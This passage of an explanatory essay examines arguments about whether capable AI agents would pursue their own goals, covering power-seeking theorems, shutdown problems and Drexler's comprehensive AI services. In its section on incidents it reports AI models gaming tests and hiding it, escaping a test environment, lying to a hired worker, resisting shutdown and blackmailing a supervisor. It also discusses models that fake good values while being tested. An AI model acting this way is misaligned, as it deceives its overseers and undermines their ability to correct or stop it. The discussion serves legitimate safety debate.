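| Chess engine | Doubtful, since its world is a board | Has a goal, but narrow intelligence and affordances | Not if the rules change and nobody reprograms it | High for winning |
| Chat model | Doubtful, since it acts only by replying | Usually has goals after tuning, not before | Partly, if someone describes the change to it | Depends on the outcome chosen |
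| The same model in a loop with tools | Yes | Yes, even without tuning | Often, since it can see an action fail and try another | High for its assigned goal, if it usually succeeds |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes, it resets its prices when customers change | Probably high for profit, but impractical to compute |

Two reasonable definitions of an agent give very different results for the translator. It isn't an agent by Drexler's test, but a brilliant translator would get a very high prediction score for the goal of accurate translation, because that goal predicts its output far better than random guessing does. Any system that is good at a task will score highly for that task. A high score is therefore worrying only when it is for an outcome that nobody assigned, such as which party the translator's readers vote for.

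The car is Drexler's first example of an agent, but with frozen software it fails the causal test, because it will turn into the ditch if a mechanic connects the steering backwards. This failure is mildly reassuring for safety, since software that can't cope with reversed steering probably won't find a way out of a locked garage either.

Chat models are harder to classify than Kenton and colleagues suggest in their remark about frozen policies. They observe that it is easy to tell a person that an action now has a different effect, because people understand language, but chat models respond to language too. If a user tells a chat model that a command that used to copy files now deletes them, the model can choose another command without any change to its weights. For safety purposes, it hardly matters whether a system finds a new way to reach an outcome by updating its weights or by reading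 a message, though strictly one could call the message just another input, like the route planner's road closure.

Putting the chat model in a loop changes the verdict in most columns, even though the model stays the same. The answer to "is this model an agent?" therefore depends on how much of the surrounding system is included. For example, an automated trading system buys and sells in order to make money, but a calculator inside it only does arithmetic.

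### Is there a real boundary?

Some critics conclude that "tool" and "agent" don't mark a real difference, because one can describe a calculator as an agent that wants to display correct sums, and anyone can turn a program that displays plans into one that executes them. Grace (2022) raises a more careful objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She finds "goal-directedness" vague, and doubts that the commercially useful kind would make a machine try to control everything.

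Grace describes a spectrum that starts with an ordinary thermostat. A thermostat that also manages the windows is further along, and a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire is near the far end. The limit is a utility maximiser, which always does whatever scores best by a single standard. No physical system can be one, because the calculations are intractable, so she calls any real system that pushes towards a goal, including a person, a "pseudo-agent" at best.

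Drexler concedes that when people ask what an agent is, everybody answers that there is no sharp definition, but that some discussions are clearly about agents and others clearly aren't. This is a good reply to the claim that the distinction is meaningless, because a vague boundary can still have clear cases on either side, such as the translator and the company. The reply helps less with a chat model that has a few tools and a user who approves most of what it does, and many commercial products are like this. A developer can also move a product across a vague boundary one feature at a time, without any single step looking important.

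Grace's example of a system partway along the spectrum is a house-tidier made of a huge number of if-then rules. For example, if it is in the hallway, it moves north, and if it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs, it raises them. It could tidy the house all day without supervision. Its prediction score for a tidy house would be high, but it would fail the causal test, because no rule tells it to look for another method when the usual one stops working. For the same reason, it would never find a method like locking the family out to keep the house tidy. The two behavioural definitions therefore disagree about the systems that Grace thinks might be useful without being dangerous.

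In 2022 Grace guessed that the training methods of the time produced something closer to this tidier than to a maximiser. Whether systems tend to move towards the maximising end is a separate question, and much of the argument about it rests on coherence theorems. Even if they do, she points out, it matters how fast they move and how far they have to go before they become dangerous. Nobody has measured where the danger begins between a rock, which is safe, and a true maximiser, which presumably isn't.

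## The view that a superintelligent agent would pursue its own goals

Grace's doubts concern one step of a longer argument. People in the own-goals camp have put that argument in different ways since 2008, but most versions rest on four premises:

1. Hard tasks select for goal-directedness. A system that succeeds at long and difficult work will be one that keeps steering towards an outcome when its plans go wrong.
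2. Training does not fix which goals result. Developers can reward good performance, but they can't choose what the system ends up pursuing.
3. Most goals favour self-preservation and resources.
4. A superintelligent system would succeed in getting both, even if people tried to stop it.

If all four are true, people who build a superintelligent agent by present methods will probably lose control of it.

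The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out much of this view in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on that paper, he applied it to a chess-playing robot. He argued that the robot would try to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't play chess while off. It would also break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Much of the later dispute is about how hard it would be to counteract them.

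His robot has exactly the goal its makers gave it, so the argument works without the second premise, provided that the assigned goal puts no limits on how the system may pursue it. If the second premise is also true, the problem is worse, because writing a more careful goal may not help.

### Do hard tasks select for goals?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defend the first premise in an online supplement, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* They suggest that curing Alzheimer's might need only some simple drug discoveries, which a system with good intuitions about drugs could make without much initiative. Cancer looks harder, and they think a cure for ageing would surely take a system persistent and strategic enough to reach a very deep understanding of biochemistry. They argue that AI companies will keep training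 their systems on harder problems, and that this training will favour systems that persist.

"Persist" describes behaviour here, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the chess computer Deep Blue had no passion for chess. A program that wins whatever its opponent does is steering the game towards checkmate, regardless of what goes on inside it. A system running a ten-year research programme would have to steer in the same way through failed experiments, bankrupt suppliers and unhelpful officials. If each setback made it switch to a different goal, it would never finish. In this behavioural sense, a system that can complete long tasks wants things almost by definition.

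It is true by definition that such an agent steers persistently toward its goals, but this doesn't establish much danger, since chess programs do the same and make no attempt to protect their power supply. However, a chess program's obstacles are all on the board. A research agent faces obstacles in the same world as its budget limit and off switch. It has to learn which ones to overcome and which to respect, and selection for persistence alone won't teach it that.

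In *The Resource Frame*, an essay revised in January 2026, Drexler challenges the premise on different grounds by contrasting what training and evolution select for. Evolution selects whole organisms, and an organism that failed to keep itself alive left no descendants, so every mental capacity in animals evolved to serve survival and reproduction. Training selects parameter settings that do well on tasks, and developers keep the designs that produce useful models. Neither process selects for the continued existence of any particular model.

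He thinks the better comparison is with domestic animals. Farmers bred cattle for docility and milk, which made them worse at surviving in the wild. Similarly, he expects training to produce "responsive agency", where a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or role. He still worries about AI, because a process that selects for pleasing people can do great damage by succeeding, as he thinks social media algorithms have done by maximising engagement.

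Drexler also grants that models can act on goals, including survival-oriented ones. They can learn to do so by imitating human text, which he calls *mimicry* and which worries Bengio and colleagues, or through reinforcement learning in an environment. He claims that such agency is "contingent", meaning that it comes from particular training and design choices, so developers can change it.

One reply is that survival doesn't have to be in the score if something in the score depends on it. The 2022 paper *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues more generally that training may strengthen power-seeking, because seeking power often leads to useful outcomes that earn reward. Penalising power-seeking whenever somebody notices it could teach a model to seek power discreetly, or only where monitoring is weak. The paper also cites a 2023 experiment in which the language models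 tuned to maximise their reward in games took the most power-seeking actions.

Drexler answers that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all, since the finished system isn't collecting rewards. This argument is stronger for short games than for tasks lasting several days. If a model gets no reward when it is interrupted or runs out of budget during a long task, training gives it direct practice at avoiding both. So Drexler shows that intelligence alone doesn't produce survival drives, but leaves open whether the training that companies prefer will produce them.

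He also claims an advantage in the burden of proof, saying that his opponents must show that *all* sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerously autonomous, while he need only show that some designs don't. But his opponents only need to show that the danger arises in the systems that companies actually build.

Grace thinks commercial pressure may not lead companies to build the dangerous kind of agent. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She imagines a system that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It forecasts business conditions and makes strategic plans, but it doesn't invent nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because its designers didn't give it that pattern of behaviour. If more single-minded systems cause unpleasant surprises, fewer customers will want them. Grace allows that the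 market would still produce more agency than is good for society, since some of the harm falls on people other than customers.

### Coherence arguments

Omohundro gave another reason to expect a system to become more goal-directed, even if its preferences start out inconsistent. Suppose a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If each trip costs $100, the traveller can go from Memphis to Chicago to New York and back to Memphis, preferring each new city to the last, and end up $300 poorer in the same place. Competitors can deliberately exploit these circular preferences. Omohundro argued that a system able to rewrite its own software would try to remove all such weaknesses in advance, and would end up behaving like the rational agent of economics.

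This *coherence argument* relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It has four axioms, which in rough terms are these:

- *Completeness.* The agent can compare any two options.
- *Transitivity.* Its preferences don't go round in circles.
- *Continuity.* If it ranks three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to it as the middle one.
- *Independence.* Mixing the same chance of some further outcome into both sides of a choice doesn't change which side it prefers.

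An agent that obeys all four behaves as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the option with the highest average utility. For example, suppose the hospital's AI prefers a cure to a treatment and a treatment to nothing. Suppose it is also indifferent between a guaranteed treatment and a 70 per cent chance of a cure. On a scale where nothing is 0 and a cure is 1, the treatment has a utility of 0.7. The AI must then prefer an 80 per cent chance of a cure to the guaranteed treatment.

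Drexler points out that the axioms are easy to satisfy. A system satisfies them if it never acts, if it values all outcomes equally, or if it acts only once and so cannot be inconsistent. A translator that works as a fixed function can draw on any amount of knowledge without violating them. Any behaviour can be described as maximising utility, by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the system did and 0 to everything else. (MacDermott and colleagues' score had the same problem with systems that pursue their own outputs.) To predict anything dangerous from the theorem, one has to assume that the system's utility depends on some lasting feature of the world, such as money or games won, and that assumption is disputed.

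The argument has more force for a system that already prefers not to waste resources and can modify itself, as Omohundro's could. Grace accepts that such a system would face some pressure towards coherence, but doubts that the pressure would reliably make it coherent. She describes an entity that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples. Grace guesses that such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones, but says she doesn't know.

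### Does training fix the goal?

Yudkowsky and Soares support the second premise with an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it gave them separate desires for hot meals, sharper axes and popular friends. Those desires served the "training target" well enough for a long time, until people became clever enough to invent birth control. On their view, an AI's drives can likewise serve its training target at first and stop serving it once the AI has new options.

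Small AI systems have already pursued goals their developers did not intend, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) collects several examples. Sometimes the developers rewarded the wrong thing. In one case, they wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face, so it learned to flip the red brick upside down. Other systems learned to pursue something related to the reward even though the reward itself was fine. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys also came to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

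David Thorstad, a philosopher who is sceptical of the whole argument, doesn't think such cases are enough to support it. An AI can be misaligned without being dangerous, for example by slightly overvaluing green tea. He argues that an AI would cause disaster only if it gave human disempowerment far too little weight, or valued something else so highly that it outweighed the harm. He thinks broadly trained systems are much less likely to fail this crudely. As an illustration, he told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

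That answer is weak evidence, because a model can know what people want without acting on it. In another supplement, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming tasks by returning the values that the tests expected instead of writing a general solution. Users reported that it sometimes hid the cheating, which suggests it at least partly understood that they wanted something else. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the cheating, which nobody had asked for, to training that rewards whatever cheating a model can get away with.

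Grace suggests that an AI that learned human values from many examples might get them only slightly wrong, and notes that people's values differ from one another anyway. An older argument holds that human values are fragile because leaving out just one component, such as boredom, might make the ideal future a single perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that a face without a nose doesn't look much like a face either, but programs that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. She makes a large exception for a system that understood its situation and faked good values until its release. Such a system could have almost any goal, so good results in training would not show that its values were good.

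### Why different goals could lead to the same subgoals

Bostrom generalised Omohundro's drives into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He named five subgoals that would help with a wide range of final goals: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. The AI researcher Stuart Russell explained self-preservation with the well-known line "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". To show why an agent would protect its goals, Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that lets an arsonist change them and ends up burning books. But he allows that an agent might change its own goals in a few unusual cases. It might delete parts it never expects to use, to save storage, or give itself a taste for revenge, to deter attackers.

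Agents with compatible goals can still come into conflict over resources. In Grace's example, one person wants all things to be red and another wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both people, but they would come into conflict once there wasn't enough energy for both projects.

Drexler accepts that the thesis is correct for agents with the right kind of goals, but denies that all capable systems have such goals. Bostrom's discussion assumes that an agent's final goals concern the future, whereas a translation system's task ends with the sentence in front of it. Seizing a data centre would take longer than translating the sentence, so it wouldn't help with the task, however intelligent the system is. During training, developers can also penalize the system for using computing power, which tends to remove any planning the task doesn't need.

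Whether a task is bounded depends more on how people specify it than on its subject. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. An instruction to play a decent game on one laptop in ten minutes could not justify that. The instruction to the hospital's AI to continue until there is a cure is worryingly close to Minsky's unbounded goal. A bounded assignment helps only if training has produced a system with no goals beyond it, so Drexler's reply to the third premise depends on an answer to the second.

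Thorstad finds three claims in the thesis. The first is that power would help many agents achieve their goals, and the second is that many agents would pursue it. The third, which the argument needs, is that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. This is a sound objection to anyone who thinks the usefulness of power is enough to establish the third claim. But it doesn't show that an AI would have such scruples, so the danger depends on whether developers can reliably instil them.

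### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give the third premise a mathematical basis. They used Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward.

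In a simple example, a robot stands in a corridor, and its only goal is to maximize its average reward in the long run. It can switch itself off for good, or go to any of three rooms and stay there. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these four final states in 24 ways. The "off" state gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, or three quarters, the robot does best by staying on.

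The proof for the general case uses swaps. Whenever a set of rewards makes "off" the best choice, swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for a particular room makes that room the best choice instead. Each arrangement that makes shutdown best therefore has a partner that doesn't, so shutdown can't be the best choice in more than half of the arrangements. When Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open, they mean at least half of the ways of rearranging rewards among states. A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises the figure to three quarters for the small environment that the original paper used. It suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

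Turner and colleagues also define power, as the average over possible goals of how well an agent could do from where it stands. For a state *s* the formula is

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

where R(*s*) is the reward for the present state, V(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can achieve from there, γ is the discount on each later step, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front stops the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2. A place from which the robot can choose between two permanent homes has 2/3, and one that offers three has 3/4.

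The theorem shows that power-seeking can follow from the structure of an agent's options, which is a good answer to people who dismiss it as a human instinct that researchers project onto machines. But the theorem covers only optimal policies in finite environments, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and agents in most real tasks can observe only part of their situation. The paper only conjectures that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and it acknowledges that nobody yet understands formally when they would disempower anyone.

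One of Thorstad's three further objections is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as seizing control. He cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who suggests that disempowering humanity might even close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

Thorstad's second objection replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the robot counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and the corridor still leads to three rooms, about 99.7 per cent of reward arrangements favour going to Dreamland. Either developers can solve the shutdown problem by telling their agents about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would regard the Dreamland states as much the same. Thorstad prefers the second conclusion. If it is right, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will value, which undermines the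 original count too.

The third is that an agent acts on the goal it has, and an agent with rearranged rewards is a different agent. Forecasting what developers will get therefore depends on knowing which reward functions training is likely to produce. Turner and colleagues recognise this and note that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though they think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

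Another formal result doesn't rely on counting. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether somebody presses its off button. Under six assumptions, if the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the pressing. Five of the assumptions are familiar conditions on rational choice. The sixth is that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button as such and cares only about what results. Many employees wouldn't meet that condition, since they want to keep their jobs but wouldn't lock the manager out to do it. The theorem therefore describes a risk but also gives designers a goal, which is to build agents that mind tampering with the button itself.

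### Would it succeed?

Omohundro expects a sufficiently intelligent system to treat every barrier as a problem to solve. If its designers made it averse to changing its own code, it might build a second system to run the changed version. A system could plausibly get around any single barrier, but the fourth premise requires it to overcome all of them together, including people who respond to its moves and the other AI systems they use to watch it. The limits on turning skill into power also apply, and they are weaker for a system that can work through computer networks than for one that needs factories or clinical trials.

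The third and fourth premises also support each other. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that instrumental convergence is more likely to predict what agents do if they can expect chances to gain absolute or near-absolute power. An agent without such chances may do better by staying useful and keeping its agreements. Grace remarks that particularly evil people mostly behave tolerably for the same reason. Good behaviour by weak systems therefore does not show that much stronger ones would behave well too.

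### What AI systems have done so far

Current systems provide some evidence about two different behaviors. A system *overreaches* if it exceeds its authority to finish an assigned task. It has a *lasting goal of its own* if it pursues the same outcome across tasks, even when that outcome conflicts with the assignment.

Most of the well-known incidents are cases of overreach. Yudkowsky and Soares recount how OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment during a computer-security challenge to repair a broken test. They stress that OpenAI had trained it to solve puzzles in general and had given it no special training as a hacker. When GPT-4 needed a worker to solve a visual puzzle of the kind websites use to exclude bots, it claimed to have a vision impairment. Both models were carrying out assigned tasks by means that nobody had approved. If LeCun's account is right, so were the agents that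 broke into Hugging Face. Claude 3.7's cheating is less clear, since it aimed to pass tests when its users wanted working code, but nothing suggests that it had an aim that outlasted the task.

Overreach supports the first and third premises better than the second. A system that overreaches pursues its task so persistently that it affects things around it, much as Omohundro predicted for a robot with an ordinary task.

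Experiments on shutdown come closer to testing for self-preservation. Thorstad describes the most comprehensive one, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who warned thirteen models partway through a series of maths problems that continuing would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided the shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

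Thorstad thinks the results for the other twelve models might count *against* widespread resistance. That seems too generous, since o3 and GPT-5 also resisted until somebody told them not to, and the resistance was concentrated in the strongest models. His better argument comes from a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind. The resistance disappeared when they told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen. It also disappeared when they gave the reason for the shutdown, which was that the model would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A system trying to survive should have resisted more when told that. The models' behaviour fits a conflict between two instructions much better than it fits a wish to go on existing.

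The best candidate for evidence that a model has a goal beyond its task is an experiment that Anthropic reported with its Claude 4 models in 2025. Claude 4 had access to fictional emails, from which it could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Blackmail goes well beyond finishing some maths problems, but a model that has read many stories could also have recognised the plot and continued it, which would be the mimicry Drexler describes. Either explanation would mean a risk to a real supervisor, though the two call for different remedies. A single scenario also can't show whether Claude 4 would protect itself in unrelated situations.

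The published results therefore show overreach fairly clearly and give little sign of a lasting goal. They are much less informative about the system Grace made an exception for, which would behave well as long as it thought somebody was testing it. Schlatter and colleagues also gave their models nothing to gain except a few more maths problems, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a model would behave if it had a real chance at power.

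## Comprehensive AI services: high capability without a central agent

The own-goals argument is about a system that pursues an outcome through everything it does. If people could get superintelligent capability without building such a system, they could accept most of the argument and still avoid its conclusion. Drexler's 2019 report describes one possible way, which he calls comprehensive AI services (CAIS). CAIS is an expanding collection of systems, each of which delivers a bounded result using bounded resources in bounded time. Some of these systems build new services, so the collection could come to do anything people want automated, even if no single system could.

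### Learning and competence

CAIS depends on Drexler's distinction between learning quickly and performing tasks well. Drexler imagines a brilliant scientist who takes a drug that blocks the formation of long-term memories. The scientist could still solve hard problems, and we would still call that person intelligent. Similarly, a frozen AI model can be capable without retaining anything new.

The distinction between learning and competence matters for safety because a system that keeps changing as it works is hard to test, and people who treat the two as one thing will assume that a very competent system must keep changing. If learning and competence are separate, developers can freeze a model, test it for months, and release exactly what they tested. However, a frozen model's behavior can still change during use, because current models take facts and instructions from their inputs, and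 some of those inputs will be unlike anything in the tests.

Drexler also separates the development of AI systems from their application. A translation service does not need the machinery that trains translators, and leaving it out makes the service cheaper and easier to check. Development can draw on far more experience than any one machine could gather. If a self-driving car meets a certain kind of accident once in fifty years, a fleet of 100,000 cars will meet it about 2,000 times a year. Engineers can collect the recordings, train a better version, test it and send it to every car. No car has to learn on its own, and the cost of training is spread over the whole fleet.

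### Recursive improvement without a self-improving agent

I. J. Good expected his ultraintelligent machine to design better machines, which would design better ones still, in an "intelligence explosion". Later writers often pictured this as a single system rewriting itself. Drexler thinks very rapid progress is plausible but that a self-rewriting system has no natural role in it. His argument takes three lines:

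1. Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time.
2. The AI research tasks that nobody has yet automated are human tasks.
3. Therefore, advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all AI research tasks, a little at a time.

The argument is valid. Sceptics will reject its first premise, which Drexler openly presents as a hypothesis, but people who already believe in an intelligence explosion can hardly do so, and they are his main audience. AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as inventing training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and laying out chips, none of which requires a system that can do everything. One service might propose a network design, another train it and a third test it. The result would be a new fixed product that could help build the next one. The technology would improve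 itself in the sense that its products would speed up its development, without any system modifying itself.

The word "all" in the conclusion matters because any work left to people limits how much AI can speed up progress. If AI did 90 per cent of the research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, progress could be at most ten times faster. At 99 per cent, the limit would be a hundred times. In 2019, automated methods could search for good network designs only within a range that people had defined, and Drexler expected new ranges and fundamental ideas to depend on human insight for some time.

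If people eventually stopped doing any of the work, they would need another way to stay in charge. Drexler distinguishes *participating* in research, which slows it down, from *guiding* it by judging its results and *monitoring* it from outside. He thinks basic research could run with very little human participation, because it produces algorithms and components that have no direct effect on the world. People would be much more involved in turning those components into applications.

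The argument shows that rapid improvement doesn't require a self-improving agent, but it shows less convincingly that people could control the process. Drexler leaves open what the monitors should look for and how they should intervene, and these questions become much harder if the research moves a hundred times faster than the monitors are used to.

### Generality and the task space

Drexler views general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new abilities. A collection of services has that ability if it includes the service of developing new services. He says the "C" in CAIS (comprehensive AI services) is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence).

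Suppose the hospital wants to predict which patients will react badly to a new drug, and no existing system can do it. A consulting service would ask the staff what they need and which mistakes they could tolerate. Other services would propose a design, train it and look for security flaws, while critics tried to make it fail. The hospital would get a new, fixed product, and the collection of services would gain an ability without any change to the services that built the product.

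Something has to decide which service should handle each request. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as points in a shared *task space*, in which similar ones lie close together. Each point is a list of numbers, called a vector, and a common measure of how close two vectors **a** and **b** are is their cosine similarity:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The top of the fraction multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and the bottom divides by the lengths of the vectors. In a toy space whose three dimensions stand for translation, medicine and images, a request to translate a surgeon's notes might be (0.8, 0.6, 0). Its similarity is 0.80 to a general translator at (1, 0, 0), 0.99 to a medical translator at (0.7, 0.7, 0), and 0.36 to an X-ray reader at (0, 0.6, 0.8), so the request would go to the medical translator. Real systems learn their dimensions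 from data and use tens to thousands of them.

Drexler pictures each service as a tile covering part of this space. A broad service is a large tile, and a task that no service can yet perform falls into a gap. A system that can train new services would cover the gap, but slowly, since the first request would wait for data and training. Full research systems would be a further fallback, broader but slower and more expensive. Matching tasks to services is practical. Drexler cites a search method that the Chinese retailer Alibaba uses to recommend products. It finds the hundred nearest neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds.

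But coordinating a large project is harder than finding a service for a well-defined task. Similarity scores are not enough to divide "cure this disease" into ten thousand smaller tasks, detect when two of them conflict, or decide when to give up on one. Drexler assigns that work to higher-level services that delegate to narrower ones. One of the main disagreements between Drexler and his critics is whether such a coordinator could remain a bounded service.

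### What the model describes and what it recommends

CAIS is partly a description of AI development and partly advice about it. The description was fairly uncontroversial in 2019, when developers were automating parts of their own work and releasing products that translated text, recognised faces or played Go. Drexler projects that this pattern can continue up to a superintelligent level. He advises sticking to it deliberately, with varied systems, competition between them, and critics assigned to find fault with proposals. He thinks it fortunate that the description and the advice agree, since companies are more likely to adopt safety measures that suit the way they already work.

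That agreement could end if companies found that a different kind of system sold better. The description would then become false, and the advice might become more important but would lose the commercial momentum that made it attractive.

The description is also hard to refute because "service" covers so much. Drexler counts an agent that does a useful job as a service, and says that anyone who proposes an AGI agent able to do something beyond CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejected it. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, worried that Drexler had replaced one fuzzy concept, AGI, with another. It is more useful to ask whether specialised systems can provide high capability without a central system that pursues its own ends, because the answer could be no.

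### How a design service would work

Engineering design is a good test because it appears to need exactly the kind of system that people fear. A useful design system has to understand the world, make plans and talk persuasively to its clients. Drexler admits that these are the classic ingredients of a dangerous agent. His response is to divide the job into its parts. If a city wanted a footbridge, his scheme would look roughly like this:

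| Subtask | What the system receives | What it returns | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Speech, sketches, references to older bridges | An informal description of the bridge | What they want, and whether the description captures it |
| Specification | The informal description | Formal requirements for load, cost, width and materials | Which goals and limits to set |
| Generation | The requirements and past designs | Candidate designs | Nothing, unless they want to change the approach |
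| Simulation and scoring | The candidates and the requirements | Scores for strength, cost and other criteria | How to trade one criterion against another |
| Library | New designs | An indexed store for later projects | What to keep or share |
| Screening | The best candidates and rival proposals | Likely costs, risks and ways each could fail | Which bridge to build, if any |
| Monitoring | Measurements from the finished bridge | Reports of faults and surprises | Whether to repair, close or redesign it |

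Generation and scoring form a loop. The generator might propose ten thousand bridges, the simulator would reject those that sway too much, and the generator would try variations on the rest. The search could be superhuman, but it would cover only bridge designs and would end when its allotted time or money ran out. If the city disliked the results, it could change the requirements or drop the project.

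Drexler points out that no component has the task of improving itself or of bringing about some state of the world, and that selection for efficiency would tend to remove any effort spent on either. Human engineers already organise their work in much this way. A single agent would still have to do all the same subtasks, and they would be harder to inspect.

He also thinks that human involvement need not slow the process, because finding out what the client wants is part of designing a bridge. AI models trained to predict what people would approve of can help with this too. For example, they could flag a design that blocks the only wheelchair route, even if no one had mentioned wheelchair access.

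The efficiency argument is a good reason to doubt that a bridge-design system would plan for world domination, but it doesn't cover cheating on the task itself. If the simulator underestimates wind, the easiest way to get a high score may be to design a bridge that exploits the error. Claude 3.7's habit of returning the values that tests expected was the same sort of shortcut, and pressure for efficiency would probably have encouraged it. Drexler proposes having other systems criticise the design and monitoring the bridge after it is built. That can work only if the critics don't share the simulator's mistake about wind. He acknowledges that human oversight has a related limit, since a system can give people what they think they want and still do them great harm.

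Drexler applies the same approach to the standard example of an AI told to cure cancer. In a paper he quotes, Nate Soares warned that such an instruction didn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody would treat biomedical research as a single task. Some systems would model cells or run experiments, others would help to allocate money, and patients, doctors, regulators and legislatures would keep their present powers. On this view, nobody has to define human welfare completely before using AI to study tumours. The reply is persuasive about a research programme that operates within the law. This arrangement offers less protection from an organisation that prefers to give one system a budget and a deadline, which Drexler would class as the risk of a bad actor.

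### What Drexler concedes

CAIS still includes stable agents with bounded tasks, such as self-driving cars, and Drexler accepts that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents.

A collection of services that can build any AI system can build a dangerous one, so CAIS would make self-modifying agents with open-ended goals easier to produce. Drexler thinks there would be little practical reason to want them. He hopes security and advisory services could contain any that people build anyway, because these services would have far greater resources than a newly built agent.

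That hope depends on which services arrive first. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, argued in 2019 that many services that reduce risk, particularly those that protect people from their own errors, need broad, general reasoning, while many that increase risk can be narrow technical problem-solvers. If so, the dangerous services will probably come earlier. Ngo agreed that this was a good point and withdrew part of his own conclusion. The objection is a serious problem for CAIS as a safety plan, because comprehensive services are by definition a long way off, and an incomplete set may include a service that designs weapons but not the advisory service that could have helped to contain it.

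Drexler also warns about misuse that involves no agent. Services could help criminals and hostile governments, or produce games and news feeds so appealing that people welcome the harm. He also allows that connected services might start to behave like an agent although nobody designed them to, and he asks for more research on when this happens. This open question is a large gap in the case for CAIS, because the model's safety depends on how the services behave together as well as individually.

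### One general learner against many narrow services

The most important objection to CAIS is that a single system that has learned many things may outperform a collection of specialists. In 2019 Drexler thought this unlikely. He pointed out that organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations have little to do with one another, so different people can learn them at the same time without losing much, and he thought the same would be true of machines. He described generality as a challenge for AI systems and said it was difficult to imagine what generalisation by a single system across the whole of human knowledge could mean.

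Drexler also cited as evidence a translation network containing thousands of small "expert" networks. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them, and during training the experts specialised in different features of language without anyone assigning those roles. He concluded that even a task that seems indivisible benefits from a division of labour. But the example also supports his critics. If one training run can produce both the specialists and the component that manages them, developers have less reason to build separate services and connect them by hand.

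Ngo objected that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. A system that combines services to carry out arbitrary new tasks needs a broad understanding of the world, and if it also has goals, it has many powerful tools for pursuing them.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had written a summary of Drexler's report, answered several of these points. He noted that a service can have broad understanding, as the translator does. He added that the coordinator could consist of bounded services, and that people could monitor which services it used and limit the information each received. Shah agreed that services would be dangerous if they turned out to have long-term goals. Ngo had guessed that Drexler would make the reply about bounded services, and thought the real disagreement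 would then be over how well a coordinator built that way could compete.

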